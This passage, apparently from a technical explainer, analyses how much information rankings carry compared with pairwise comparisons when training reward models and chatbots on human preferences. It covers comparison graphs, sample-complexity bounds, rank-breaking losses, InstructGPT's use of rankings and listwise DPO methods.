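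*Information capacity in the weak-signal approximation* (Kostal, 2010) derives the general formula for noisy signals such as those in neurons. If the unknown quantities vary only slightly around their expected values, the mutual information is about half the trace of the Fisher information matrix times the prior covariance matrix. *On Information Regularization* (Corduneanu and Jaakkola, 2012) obtains the same formula for classification labels, which are discrete, as rankings are. The error in that version shrinks with the cube of the spread, faster than the information, which shrinks with the square.

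Suppose the learner expects all K responses to have the same utility, with an independent uncertainty of standard deviation s around each. The total Fisher information in a ranking is half its equivalent number of comparisons, or K − H, so

mutual information ≈ ½ × s² × (K − H) nats

For K = 2 this is s²/4, as before. Only uncertainty about the differences between responses counts here, because ranking a set can't show whether the whole set is good or bad.

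When s is 0.2, a ranking of four responses provides 0.055 bits of information about the utilities, and a ranking of nine provides about 0.18 bits. Before asking for a ranking, the learner considers every order equally likely, so the entropy of the answer is log₂(24), or 4.6 bits, for four responses and log₂(362,880), or 18.5 bits, for nine. Roughly 99% of that entropy is therefore noise in both cases. The learner would need at least about 18 rankings of four to gain one bit about the utilities, compared with about 70 pairwise comparisons.

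Suppose instead that the responses are so far apart that the annotator never makes a mistake, and that the learner has no idea of their order. All the entropy in the answer is then information about the order. A ranking provides nearly log₂(K!) bits, where K! is the number of possible orders, and a best-of-K choice provides nearly log₂(K).

| Answer | Information about the order when options are far apart | Information about the utilities when they are similar (s = 0.2) |
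|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 bit | 0.014 bits |
| Best of four | 2.0 bits | 0.022 bits |
| Ranking of four | 4.6 bits | 0.055 bits |
| Best of nine | 3.2 bits | 0.026 bits |
| Ranking of nine | 18.5 bits | 0.18 bits |

The middle column also gives the learner's predictive entropy, which is the same in both situations. A learner that chose questions by predictive entropy would therefore overestimate how much a ranking of nine similar responses reveals by a factor of about 100.

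Claims about how much rankings reveal often rely on the numbers in the middle column. For example, *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes that annotators pick from a list of K items instead of labelling one at a time, and puts the gain at up to log₂(K) more bits than an ordinary label. That is a maximum, and a choice among four similar responses provides about a hundredth of log₂(K) bits.

Similarity between the options reduces the amount of information by a factor of about 70 to 100, but it reduces the advantage of a ranking over a single pair by only a sixth to a third. A ranking of four options carries 4.6 times as much information as one pair when the options are far apart, and 3.8 times as much when they are similar. For nine options, the ratio falls from 18.5 to 12.3.

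This follows from Kostal's formula, in which a smaller prior covariance lowers the value of pairs and rankings by the same factor. The prior covariance is tiny when the learner knows that the options are similar. Switching from pairs to rankings therefore cannot make up for a set of near-identical responses. It only yields more information for the same annotator effort, whichever set the developer has chosen.

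When options are far apart, one ranking may settle their order but reveals almost nothing about the size of the gaps between them. A ranking of similar options reveals a little about both, so the learner needs many rankings to determine either.

### Linking many short rankings

So far, the annotator has ranked every option. A developer with hundreds of responses to compare cannot ask anyone to rank them all, so each annotator sees only a few. The precision of the learner's utility estimates then depends on how these short lists overlap.

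Hajek and colleagues describe the overlap with a comparison graph. Each option is a point, and a link joins two options if an annotator has ranked them together. A ranking of K options adds a weight of 1/(K − 1) to each link between them, so the weights of an option's links add up to the number of rankings it appears in. If annotators compare A with B once and B with C once, the graph is a chain with two links, each of weight 1.

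A matrix called the Laplacian summarises the graph. Its diagonal contains each option's total link weight, and its other entries are the link weights with a minus sign. For the chain A–B–C, with a semicolon between the rows, it is

[1, −1, 0; −1, 2, −1; 0, −1, 1]

Each eigenvalue of this matrix measures how much evidence the answers give about one pattern of differences between the utilities. One eigenvalue is always zero, since no comparison can detect a constant added to every utility. The eigenvalue for the gap between A and C is 1, and the eigenvalue for the distance of B from the average of A and C is 3. The answers give less evidence about the gap between A and C because nobody compared them directly. One comparison between them would raise that eigenvalue from 1 to 3.

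The spectral gap is the smallest eigenvalue after the zero, and it measures how well the data cover the least-covered pattern. If the graph splits into two unconnected pieces, the spectral gap is zero, and no amount of data within the pieces can show which piece is better. For example, when annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, their comparisons can't show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

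When all utilities are equal and all rankings have the same length, the Fisher information matrix is the Laplacian multiplied by 1 − H/K. This is the K − H from the value of a ranking, divided by the number of options. Hajek and colleagues use it to derive a Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate. For n options with eigenvalues λ₂ to λₙ after the zero, and for the utilities that are hardest to estimate, it is

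total squared error ≥ (1/λ₂ + … + 1/λₙ) / (1 − H/K)

The graph determines the numerator and the length of the rankings the denominator, so a developer can consider the two separately.

Another of their proofs suggests interpreting 1 − H/K as the share of information that remains when a ranking keeps only the order of the annotator's noisy impressions. In the proof, an oracle reveals the impressions as numbers, each of which carries exactly 1 unit of Fisher information about the utility of its option. The share that remains is 25% for a pair, 48% for a ranking of four and 69% for a ranking of nine. Because it can never exceed 100%, even a very long ranking gives at most four times as much information per option read as a pair.

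Hajek and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 1,024 options. They generated full rankings and cut them into shorter ones of equal length, ranging from 512 options down to 2, so that every option appeared equally often at every length. With equal utilities and plenty of data, the squared error was about four times as large for pairs as for the longest lists. With utilities spread evenly between −2 and 2, it was about six times as large.

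The shape of the graph can matter as much as the length of the rankings. Suppose a developer has ten responses of nearly equal value and can pay for 900 pairwise comparisons. Applying the equal-utility formula to four ways of spending them gives these standard errors for the gap between two responses:

| Pairs the annotators compare | Comparisons per pair | Spectral gap | Smallest standard error | Largest standard error |
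|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | 20 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One response against each of the others | 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| All pairs within two groups of five, plus one pair across | 43 | 13 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| A chain, each response against the next | 100 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Comparing each pair of neighbours in the chain 100 times measures the gap between them no better than comparing every pair 20 times, because in the full design the other 44 pairs provide indirect evidence about each gap. The chain lacks this evidence, and its error accumulates over the nine links from one end to the other.

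In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that such differences grow with the number of options. For a fixed number of comparisons, the worst-case total squared error of the first two designs grows with the square of the number of options, which is the best any design can achieve. For the chain and the two groups, it grows at least as fast as the cube. These two designs also had the largest errors in their simulations. They also find that replacing pairs with best-of-K choices changes their bounds only by a constant factor, which is consistent with a favourite never being worth more than two comparisons. For full rankings, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports a proof by Lee, Yi and Oh that longer lists can speed up learning.

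A developer can get a good graph by giving each annotator a random selection of options. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian always add up to the total number of responses that annotators read, counting repeats, which is 1,800 for every design in the table. Because the sum is fixed, the error bound is lowest when all the eigenvalues except the zero are equal, as they are when annotators compare all pairs equally often. Hajek and colleagues show that random assignment comes close to this, because it is unlikely to leave any group of options with only weak links to the rest. They also use the oracle to prove that no assignment can do much better, since the error with random assignment exceeds the lower limit by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of options.

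Random assignment also works when there are too many pairs to compare them all. Comparing every pair of 1,000 responses once would take 499,500 judgments. Comparing each response with about ten others chosen at random takes only about 5,000, and the resulting graph usually has no weakly linked groups. Shah and colleagues recommend sparse, well-connected graphs like this when data are limited.

Longer lists and a well-connected graph complement each other. In the example with ten responses, the developer could use the 1,800 readings for 450 rankings of four instead of 900 pairs. If the lists cover all pairs about equally often, the standard error of every gap falls from 0.20 to 0.14. With pairs alone, the same precision would take about 1,725 comparisons, or 3,450 readings.

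## Proven effects of list length on learning speed

The values in the last section measure precision for given lists once the learner's estimates are close to the truth. Theorists use sample-complexity guarantees to study a learner that instead starts with no knowledge of the utilities and chooses each question based on earlier answers. Such a guarantee gives a number of questions that is enough to find an option within ε of the best, with a probability of failure of at most δ, whatever the utilities are. A lower bound gives a number of questions that every learner needs in the worst case, however well it chooses them.

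### Finding a near-best option

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied whether longer lists reduce the number of questions a learner needs. Their learner shows K of n options at a time and receives either the best of the K or a ranking of the top m. They accept an option if it would beat the best one with probability above ½ − ε. On the log-odds scale, this allows a gap of up to about 4ε, so a tolerance of 0.05 accepts anything within 0.2 of the best. If all the options are that close together, they all qualify and the learner needs no questions. Separating them requires a smaller ε, and halving ε quadruples the number of questions, as it did for a single pair.

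When the annotator names only the favourite, the worst-case number of questions is of order

(n/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

for every list length. "Of order" means that constant factors are left out. Showing ten options instead of two therefore saves at most a constant factor.

The Trace-the-Best algorithm illustrates how list length affects learning speed. To search n options using lists of K, it keeps a provisional favourite and shows it alongside K − 1 new options, asking for the best of the list (2K/ε²) × ln(2n/δ) times. A new option replaces the favourite if it clearly beats it, counting only the questions that one of the two won. The algorithm then moves on to the next K − 1 options. Longer lists mean fewer batches, but each option wins only about one question in K, so every batch needs proportionally more questions. For 100 options, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the algorithm asks about 1.3 million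 questions with pairs and 730,000 with lists of ten. These budgets are extremely cautious, but their ratio is 1.8, which matches the value of a best-of-ten choice given by the formula 2(K − 1)/K.

The lower bound shows that no other algorithm can avoid this. The proof starts with a case where one option leads by about 4ε, or 0.2 in this example, and all the others are tied. It then considers n − 1 alternative cases, each of which raises a different one of the tied options by 0.4, making it the best. A reliable learner has to give a different answer in each case, so it must collect evidence about every option separately, and only lists that contain an option provide evidence about it.

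Suppose the learner compares two tied options. Raising the value of one by 0.4 would lift its win rate from 50% to 60%. In a list of ten tied options, the same change would lift its win rate from 10% to 14%, which is harder to notice. The expected evidence of the change per question, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, is 0.020 nats for the pair and 0.008 for the list. The list tests ten options instead of two, so its total evidence across options is about twice as large, but this total levels off as the list grows.

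Saha and Gopalan also offer a rougher explanation: naming the winner among K options provides about ln K bits, not much more than a pair does. By that reasoning, a choice among 1,000 options would still be ten times as informative as a pair, but when the options are nearly equal, almost all of those bits are noise.

A top-m ranking reduces the worst-case requirement by a factor of m, to order (n/(mε²)) × ln(1/δ), because the evidence from successive choices adds up and each choice contributes at most about as much as the first. The local information count from the last section closely matches this reduction. For lists of ten near-equal options, the top two carry 2.0 times as much information as the favourite alone, the top five 4.8 times and the full ranking 7.9 times.

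The same pattern holds for ranking all n options. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), Saha and Gopalan prove that longer lists do not improve the rate when each response names only the favourite, but improve it m-fold when each response ranks the top m. The tolerance ε is a difference in weight, exp(u), with the largest weight set to 1. Near the top of the order, a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to a gap in u of about 0.05. Near the bottom, it allows much larger gaps, so options with weights of 0.01 and 0.02 count as interchangeable even though they differ in u by 0.7.

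### When longer lists do help

A worst-case guarantee has to cover near-ties, so it can hide savings on easier problems. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, derive a bound that depends on the actual utilities. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of best-of-K choices needed to find the single best option is of order

(W/K) × (sum over the other options of 1/(1 − weight)²)

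The best option has a weight of 1, and W is the sum of the K largest weights, where K is the list length. If all the options are nearly equal, W is close to K and list length has little effect on the number of questions needed. If one option dominates, W is close to 1 and the number of questions falls by a factor of up to K.

Chen, Li and Mao (2017), in *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking*, reach a similar conclusion for finding a set of top options. List length affects only one term in their bound, n/K, the number of lists needed to show every option once. Their matching lower bound holds even for a learner that knows all the utility values but not which option has which.

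Suppose one response out of 1,000 is better than all the rest, which are tied. If its lead is 0.2, the terms of the bound add up to about 31,700 for pairs and 31,300 for lists of ten, leaving out constants and logarithms. If its lead is 4, they add up to about 520 for pairs and 120 for lists of ten. With the smaller lead, the best response wins only 12% of the lists of ten that contain it, so the learner has to see it win many times before it stands out. With the larger lead, it wins 86% of them, and one question can eliminate nine rivals.

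Asking for more of the ranking, by contrast, helps most with options close to the best. The 2019 bound for top-m rankings divides the terms for those options by m, but no option's term can fall below 1. The saving is therefore m-fold for close options and disappears for distant ones, which a single choice already rules out. In Saha and Gopalan's simulations on four sets of utilities, averaged over 50 runs each, doubling m roughly halved the number of questions. A developer whose responses are all similar gains little from adding responses to a best-of-K question, but a good deal from asking the annotator to rank more of them.

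### Bounds for rewards based on features

These results treat every option's utility as a separate unknown, so the number of questions needed grows with n. A reward model shares information between responses through their features. The theory for this case usually assumes that utility is a weighted sum of d known features. A chatbot's choices after T rankings are usually judged by their shortfall, the average gap in utility, over prompts, between the best available response and the one with the highest estimated utility.

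For several years, the proven guarantees got worse as lists got longer. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) bound the error by a quantity that grows with K², where K is the list length. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) report that the bounds of Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) and Thekumparampil and colleagues (2024), who both choose questions by optimal design, grow with K³. Lee and colleagues then prove the first bound that shrinks as K grows. In the table, B is a limit on the length of the weight vector, and logarithms and constants are omitted.

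| Result | Quantity bounded | Order of the bound | Change from K = 2 to K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Shortfall | exp(B) × K² × √(d/T) | 16 times larger |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Prediction error | exp(B) × K³ × d/√T | 64 times larger |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | Prediction error | exp(B) × K³ × d/√T | 64 times larger |
| Lee and colleagues, upper bound | Shortfall | d/√(KT) | Half as large |
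| Lee and colleagues, lower bound | Shortfall | d/(K√T) | A quarter as large |

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the best possible error cannot grow with K, because a learner that receives a ranking of eight responses can ignore six of them and keep an ordinary pairwise comparison. The growth in the upper bounds in the first three rows must therefore come from loose proofs, and it does not show that longer rankings slow learning. Zhu and colleagues say their bound is likely to be loose in K, which they treat as a small constant because people struggle to compare more than a few items. They also prove a bound without the K² for a method that splits rankings into pairs, although that method is less precise when data are plentiful.

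### How the shrinking bound works

The algorithm of Lee and colleagues is called M-AUPO, for "Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization". In each round it receives a random prompt with N candidate responses and selects up to K for the annotator to rank. It keeps a running matrix of the information collected so far, from which it can calculate how uncertain it is about the gap between any two responses. In the simpler of its two versions, it scores a list S by

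(1/number of responses in S) × (sum over pairs in S of p(1 − p) × squared uncertainty about the gap)

where p is the predicted win rate of one response over the other. A pair scores highly if the learner does not know the gap and the answer would be sensitive to it. The algorithm starts with the highest-scoring pair, then repeatedly adds the response that raises the score most. It stops at K responses or when every addition would lower the score. The annotator ranks the list, and the algorithm updates its estimates and its matrix.

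If all the estimated utilities are equal, adding a response never lowers this score, so the algorithm fills every place on the list. If the utilities differ, adding a response whose features are close to the average of those already chosen can lower the score.

The proof compares the selected list with the pair made up of the truly best response and the one ranked best by the final estimates. The learner cannot identify this pair in advance, but the selected list always scores at least as high as any pair. Multiplying a list's score by its length gives the total uncertainty that its ranking addresses. Summed over all T rounds, these totals are at most of order d, up to a logarithmic factor, because each ranking reduces the uncertainty left for later ones. If every list has K responses, the average squared uncertainty about the pair is therefore at most of order d/(KT). Taking the square root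 and multiplying by √d, to account for errors spread over all the features at once, gives a shortfall of order d/√(KT). For a fixed target shortfall, the number of rankings needed is inversely proportional to K, as in Saha and Gopalan's results for full rankings.

The lower bound of d/(K√T) leaves a gap of √K, so it does not by itself rule out an algorithm whose error falls faster with list length. The local information count suggests that no such algorithm exists. The total Fisher information in a ranking of near-equal options is K − H, which grows in proportion to K for long lists, so the error should fall as 1/√K. For short lists the predicted improvement is somewhat larger. Going from pairs to rankings of nine should divide the error by 3.5, compared with 2.1 for the square root alone, because each response read also becomes more informative. The oracle argument of Hajek and colleagues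 limits that extra gain to a factor of two.

The extra factor in the lower bound comes from one step of its proof. To bound the evidence in a ranking, Lee and colleagues sum a contribution from every remaining response at each of up to K choices, which gives K². Each contribution should be multiplied by the probability of choosing that response, but the proof replaces this probability with 1. The responses in the proof are nearly equal, so the probability is about 1/r when r of them remain. Keeping this probability would reduce K² to K and should raise the lower bound to d/√(KT), in line with the upper bound.

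These guarantees are all stated in terms of the number of questions, although annotators spend time on every response they read. T rankings of K responses take KT readings, and a bound of d/√(KT) depends only on that product. The bound is therefore the same for 1,000 rankings of eight responses as for 4,000 pairs, since both take 8,000 readings. Such bounds leave out constant factors, including the advantage of rankings per response read, which is at most fourfold for near-equal options. Longer lists do worse when annotators choose only a favourite, because the number of questions needed stays the same and the reading grows in proportion to K.

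### Large rewards and the warm-up phase

Lee and colleagues also remove the factor exp(B) from the main term of the bound. Earlier proofs include it because they in effect assume that every comparison might be as lopsided as the weights permit. Large weights permit large gaps, and an answer gives little information about a large gap.

The new proof leaves the algorithm unchanged and divides its rounds into two groups. In warm-up rounds, the learner is still very uncertain about at least one pair of responses, and the number of such rounds is limited. In all other rounds, its final estimates are accurate enough that the response they rank highest is at most 1 unit worse than the best. The comparison between these two responses is therefore never very lopsided, and its p(1 − p) is at least 0.197.

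The exponential factor still appears in a second term, which covers the warm-up rounds. In the simpler version this term is of order d² × exp(6B)/T, so it shrinks faster than the main term and eventually becomes negligible. With five features, lists of five and B equal to 1, however, the main term becomes the larger of the two only after about 20 million rankings, if the omitted constants are similar. The version that uses the full Plackett-Luce likelihood has an additional K⁴ in this second term. The theorem therefore describes how learning speed changes in the very long run, and evidence about realistic amounts of data has to come from experiments.

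### Experiments with simulated annotators

Lee and colleagues first simulated 100 prompts with 100 responses each, described by five features. Utilities lay between −1 and 1, so no two differed by more than 2. They ran 200 rounds, repeated 20 times, with lists of up to 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10 responses. The shortfall shrank as the lists grew. With lists of five, it ended at 0.04 when M-AUPO used the full likelihood and 0.02 when it used rank-breaking, which splits each ranking into pairs. Three alternatives ended between 0.07 and 0.17: random lists, pairs that combine the current favourite with a random response, and DopeWolfe, the algorithm of Thekumparampil and colleagues.

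They then used two collections of real text, TREC-DL with 100 candidate answers per question and NECTAR with seven. From each they sampled 5,000 prompts and represented the answers by 2,048 features taken from a small language model, Gemma-2B. No person ranked anything. A reward model based on Mistral-7B played the annotator, and its scores also served as the true utilities. After 20,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs, longer lists again gave smaller shortfalls. With lists of three, on a rescaled measure, the results were:

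| Data | M-AUPO | Range of the three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-DL | 0.22 | 0.29 to 0.58 |
| NECTAR | 0.17 | 0.21 to 0.23 |

The comparison with DopeWolfe is not entirely even, because DopeWolfe is designed for a single prompt. When Lee and colleagues simulated that case, it did slightly better than M-AUPO. In the text experiments, they also limited its search to at most 1,000 candidate lists per round to save computing time, which they suggest may explain its poor result on TREC-DL.

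According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the theoretical gain from longer lists requires selecting suitably informative observations. But in the experiments, the shortfall also fell as K grew for random lists and for DopeWolfe, whose proven bound grows with K³. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the rankings themselves, as the local count predicts, and careful selection adds to it.

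M-AUPO did not always rank as many responses as it was allowed. With a limit of seven, it chose an average of 6.98 responses on TREC-DL and 4.76 on NECTAR, where the whole set had seven. In the simulations, it filled lists of ten, but with a limit of 50 it chose about 19 with the full likelihood and 22 with rank-breaking. The upper bound depends on the number of responses actually ranked, so raising the limit beyond the number M-AUPO chooses does not improve the guarantee.

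The simulated annotator never tires, so these experiments cannot show how many responses a person can rank before the later choices become less reliable.

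## Training a reward model on rankings

A developer can train a reward model on rankings in two ways. One uses the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole list. The other, rank-breaking, splits each ranking into pairs and applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to each pair. M-AUPO did better with rank-breaking in simulation, even though the pairs in a ranking are not independent. Rank-breaking loses little precision as long as the developer keeps the right pairs.

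### Two losses for one ranking

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently gives them the scores a, b, c and d. The whole-list loss has one term for each of the annotator's three choices:

whole-list loss = −log[exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d))] − log[exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d))] − log[exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(d))]

The split loss has one term for each of the six pairs:

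split loss = −log σ(a − b) − log σ(a − c) − log σ(a − d) − log σ(b − c) − log σ(b − d) − log σ(c − d)

The last terms are identical, because a choice between two options is a pairwise comparison. The other terms differ, and so does the way each loss moves the scores. If all four scores start out equal, the slopes of the two losses push them as follows:

| Place in the ranking | Push from the whole-list loss | Push from the split loss |
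|---|---|---|
| First | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Second | +0.42 | +0.5 |
| Third | −0.08 | −0.5 |
| Fourth | −1.08 | −1.5 |

The spacing of the pushes matters, but their overall size matters little because the developer can rescale a loss. The split loss moves the scores in equal steps, so with many rankings of the same options, its result depends only on each option's average rank. The whole-list loss makes the step from third to fourth place three times as large as the step from first to second, because the Gumbel noise behind the Plackett-Luce model has a longer tail on the high side. With this noise, a mediocre response can easily seem good enough to come first, but a good response seldom seems bad enough to come last.

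### Which pairs to keep

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true utilities as rankings accumulate. Splitting a full ranking into all its pairs gives a consistent estimate because, under the Plackett-Luce model, each pair taken on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score therefore averages zero when the scores are right. Dependence between pairs makes this gradient vary more from one ranking to the next than it would if the pairs were independent, but doesn't change its average.

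It might seem tidier to keep only adjacent pairs (first over second, second over third and so on), since they are enough to write the ranking down. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, prove that this is inconsistent unless all the options are exactly equal. Suppose A, B and C have odds weights of 4, 2 and 1. In 105 rankings, the model predicts these numbers of each order:

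| A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

A is ahead of B in 70 rankings and behind in 35, which gives the correct odds of 2. But C is between them in 26 of those rankings, and A is ahead in 20 of the 26. Using only adjacent pairs excludes these 26 comparisons and leaves 50 against 29, or odds of 1.72. For A against C, the odds fall from 4 to 2.75. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the adjacent pairs would converge to weights of about 2.9, 1.8 and 1, and more rankings would not correct them.

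The bias persists when the options are similar. The slopes in the first table imply that adjacent pairs recover a fixed share of each small gap: 75% with lists of three, 61% with four and 34% with nine. The scores would still be in the right order, but with lists of nine, a gap of 0.2 between two responses would shrink to 0.07. Under the penalised objective with τ at 0.1, the chatbot would then double its odds in favour of the better response instead of multiplying them by 7.

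Other selections of pairs exaggerate the gaps. Keeping only the best against the worst in each ranking of three gives A odds of 3.3 over B. An annotator who names just the worst option causes a similar problem:

| Pair | True odds | All pairs | Adjacent pairs | Favourite against the rest | Worst against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 2 | 1.72 | 2 | 2.73 |
| B over C | 2 | 2 | 1.84 | 2 | 2.13 |
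| A over C | 4 | 4 | 2.75 | 4 | 5.82 |

Comparing the favourite with each of the other options gives correct odds because of Luce's axiom. If A is twice as likely as B to be chosen when only those two are offered, the axiom makes A twice as likely as B to be the favourite of any larger set that contains both. When people rank from the top down, the odds of being ranked last need not stay constant in this way.

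Building on the earlier proofs, Khetan and Oh (2016) state the general condition in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. If a learner knows an option's exact place, it may compare that option with everything ranked below it, as long as it gives all those comparisons the same weight. Any other pair can bias the result. The condition matters most for incomplete answers, such as an unordered group of favourites followed by one option whose exact place is known. Calculating the exact likelihood of such an answer can require adding up the probabilities of every possible order of the group. The main computational advantage of splitting the answer into pairs is that it avoids this sum. Full and top-m rankings don't require the sum, so splitting them has no such advantage.

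In a simulation with lists of 128 options and eight known places in each, Khetan and Oh found that the error of estimates from the valid pairs kept falling in proportion to the number of rankings. Estimates from randomly chosen pairs with equal weights generally converged to the wrong values. But with few rankings, an inconsistent method can have the smaller error because its estimates vary less.

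### What splitting costs when options are similar

When the options have equal utilities, the first table also shows how much precision the split loss gives up. The whole-list pushes are the slopes of the true log-probability, so no consistent method can use the ranking better in the long run. The share of the Fisher information that another method keeps is the squared correlation between its pushes and these. For four options, the products of the two columns add up to 3.00, the squares of the split pushes to 5.00 and the squares of the whole-list pushes to 1.92, so

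share kept = 3.00² / (5.00 × 1.92) = 94%

For K options the same sums give

share kept = 3K(K − 1) / (4(K + 1)(K − H))

where K − H is again the total Fisher information in a full ranking, with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

| Number of options (K) | Information kept by all pairs | Information kept by pairs with no option in common | Overstatement if all pairs count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 43% | 1.3-fold |
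| 4 | 94% | 52% | 1.6-fold |
| 5 | 92% | 37% | 1.8-fold |
| 9 | 87.5% | 32% | 2.9-fold |
| Very large | 75% | 25% | no limit |

A developer who splits rankings of four into all pairs therefore needs about 6% more rankings to match the whole-list loss, and one who splits rankings of nine needs 14% more. Hajek and colleagues analyse a method that keeps the pairs independent by breaking each ranking into pairs that share no option. This method loses far more information, about half of what a ranking of four contains.

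The last column divides the number of pairs by the number of independent comparisons the ranking is worth, so it is 6/3.83 for four options and 36/12.34 for nine. Overstating the evidence misleads a learner that uses its own uncertainty to determine when to stop or what to query next. When the options are nearly equal, multiplying the split loss by 3/(K + 1) corrects the overstatement and also accounts for the information lost by splitting. The factor is 0.6 for rankings of four and 0.3 for rankings of nine.

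Weighting the comparisons differently can recover most of the lost precision. Khetan and Oh divide the weight of each comparison by the number of options ranked below the winner, so that the first choice, which produces the most pairs, does not dominate. When utilities are equal, this keeps 97% of the information for lists of four and of nine options, and dividing instead by the number of options still available, including the winner, makes the gradients match those of the whole-list loss exactly. In simulations with lists of the top-ranked options from sets of 128, with utilities from −2 to 2, Khetan and Oh's weights were as accurate as the whole-list likelihood, and equal weights were less accurate.

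Zhu and colleagues compare the two losses for a reward model that computes utility from known features. They prove that both converge to the true feature weights and that the whole-list estimate has lower variance when data are plentiful. In their simulations of 10 to 500 rankings with three random features, the whole-list loss gave a smaller error, and the difference was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four, as expected from the table.

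These comparisons all assume that people follow the Plackett-Luce model. The split loss assumes less, because it relies only on the probabilities for pairs. It correctly recovers the utilities of the annotator described earlier, who ranks by repeatedly removing the worst response and agrees with the Bradley-Terry model on every pair. The whole-list loss estimates them incorrectly, shrinking every gap between near-equal options by 12% with lists of four and by 21% with lists of nine. With enough data, this bias matters more than needing 6% or 14% fewer rankings.

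Real rankings can also depart from the Plackett-Luce model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested a fast method based on all pairs. On simulated Plackett-Luce rankings of ten options, it had as low a squared error as the whole-list likelihood. On 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the whole-list method did better, and they attribute the change to the model's poor fit. However, they had no independent measure of how much people liked each sushi, so they took the whole-list estimate from all 5,000 rankings as the truth, which could only favour the whole-list method.

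### How developers have used rankings

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to pick the best of four pieces of text and trained the reward model on the probability of that choice, which is the first term of the whole-list loss. OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries used comparisons between two outputs instead.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, then moved to rankings of four to nine responses to collect comparisons faster. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. About 40 contractors provided the project's data, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

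The researchers first shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on it eight separate times. The researchers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together as a single batch element, which considerably improved accuracy on new comparisons. This also saved computing time, because the network had to score each response only once.

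This remedy is aimed at how a neural network memorises repeated examples, and it doesn't change how much information the split loss extracts from a ranking. The whole-list loss also scores each response once and processes the ranking as a unit, so it would have had the same practical advantages.

InstructGPT's loss also divides the total for each ranking by its number of pairs. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, explains that this stops prompts with more responses from dominating the training. But longer rankings provide more evidence. If the options are near-equal and the model holds, a ranking of nine should get three times the weight of a ranking of four, but averaging weights them equally. In an even mix of the two lengths, averaging keeps 75% of the information that the best weighting of the same pairs would. Averaging loses more information than splitting the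 rankings into pairs does, though a developer worried about overfitting to a few prompts might accept this.

Reward models are still usually trained on pairs. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry loss as the standard, usually with a single pass through the data. *RLBFF* (2025) likewise trains its Bradley-Terry model for one pass over the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, because such models are known to overfit beyond that. Lambert cites the Starling models, an early family of chatbots, as an example of training with a whole-list loss. He adds that many projects have modified the pairwise loss without agreeing on a best practice. Llama 2, for instance, added a margin for how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, and Llama 3 dropped it after the benefit diminished.

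### Training the chatbot directly on rankings

Much of the recent work on whole lists skips the separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the chatbot itself on preference data. DPO defines a response's score by how much more likely the chatbot has become to produce it:

score = β × log(probability under the current chatbot / probability under the original chatbot)

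Here β sets the scale. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry loss gives ordinary DPO, and putting it into the whole-list loss gives a version for rankings. Strictly, the reward also contains a term that depends only on the prompt and would be very hard to calculate. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this term cancels at every choice in the ranking because it is the same for all responses to one prompt.

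Researchers have adapted this loss to many kinds of data. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies it to ranked descriptions of videos. *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first term, so the loss compares one good response with several rejected ones. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses automatic checkers instead of annotators and treats the comparisons within a group of responses as one ranking event. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* allows for errors in the ranking, whereas earlier robust methods mainly dealt with pairs.

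Other methods change how much each comparison counts. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes LiPO, which weights each pair by its effect on a measure of ranking quality. Putting two similar responses in the wrong order may then count for little or a lot, depending on the measure and not on how much the pair reveals about the gap between them.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, observe that most alignment methods still use pairs and argue that splitting a ranking into pairs is inefficient. That inefficiency is 8% for lists of five near-equal responses, according to the formula above. Their method, f-RPO, trains the chatbot to separate responses that tend to rank high from those that tend to rank low, giving more weight to pairs that are far apart in the ranking. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting scores never reverse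 the true order, but the proof does not cover the size of the gaps between scores.

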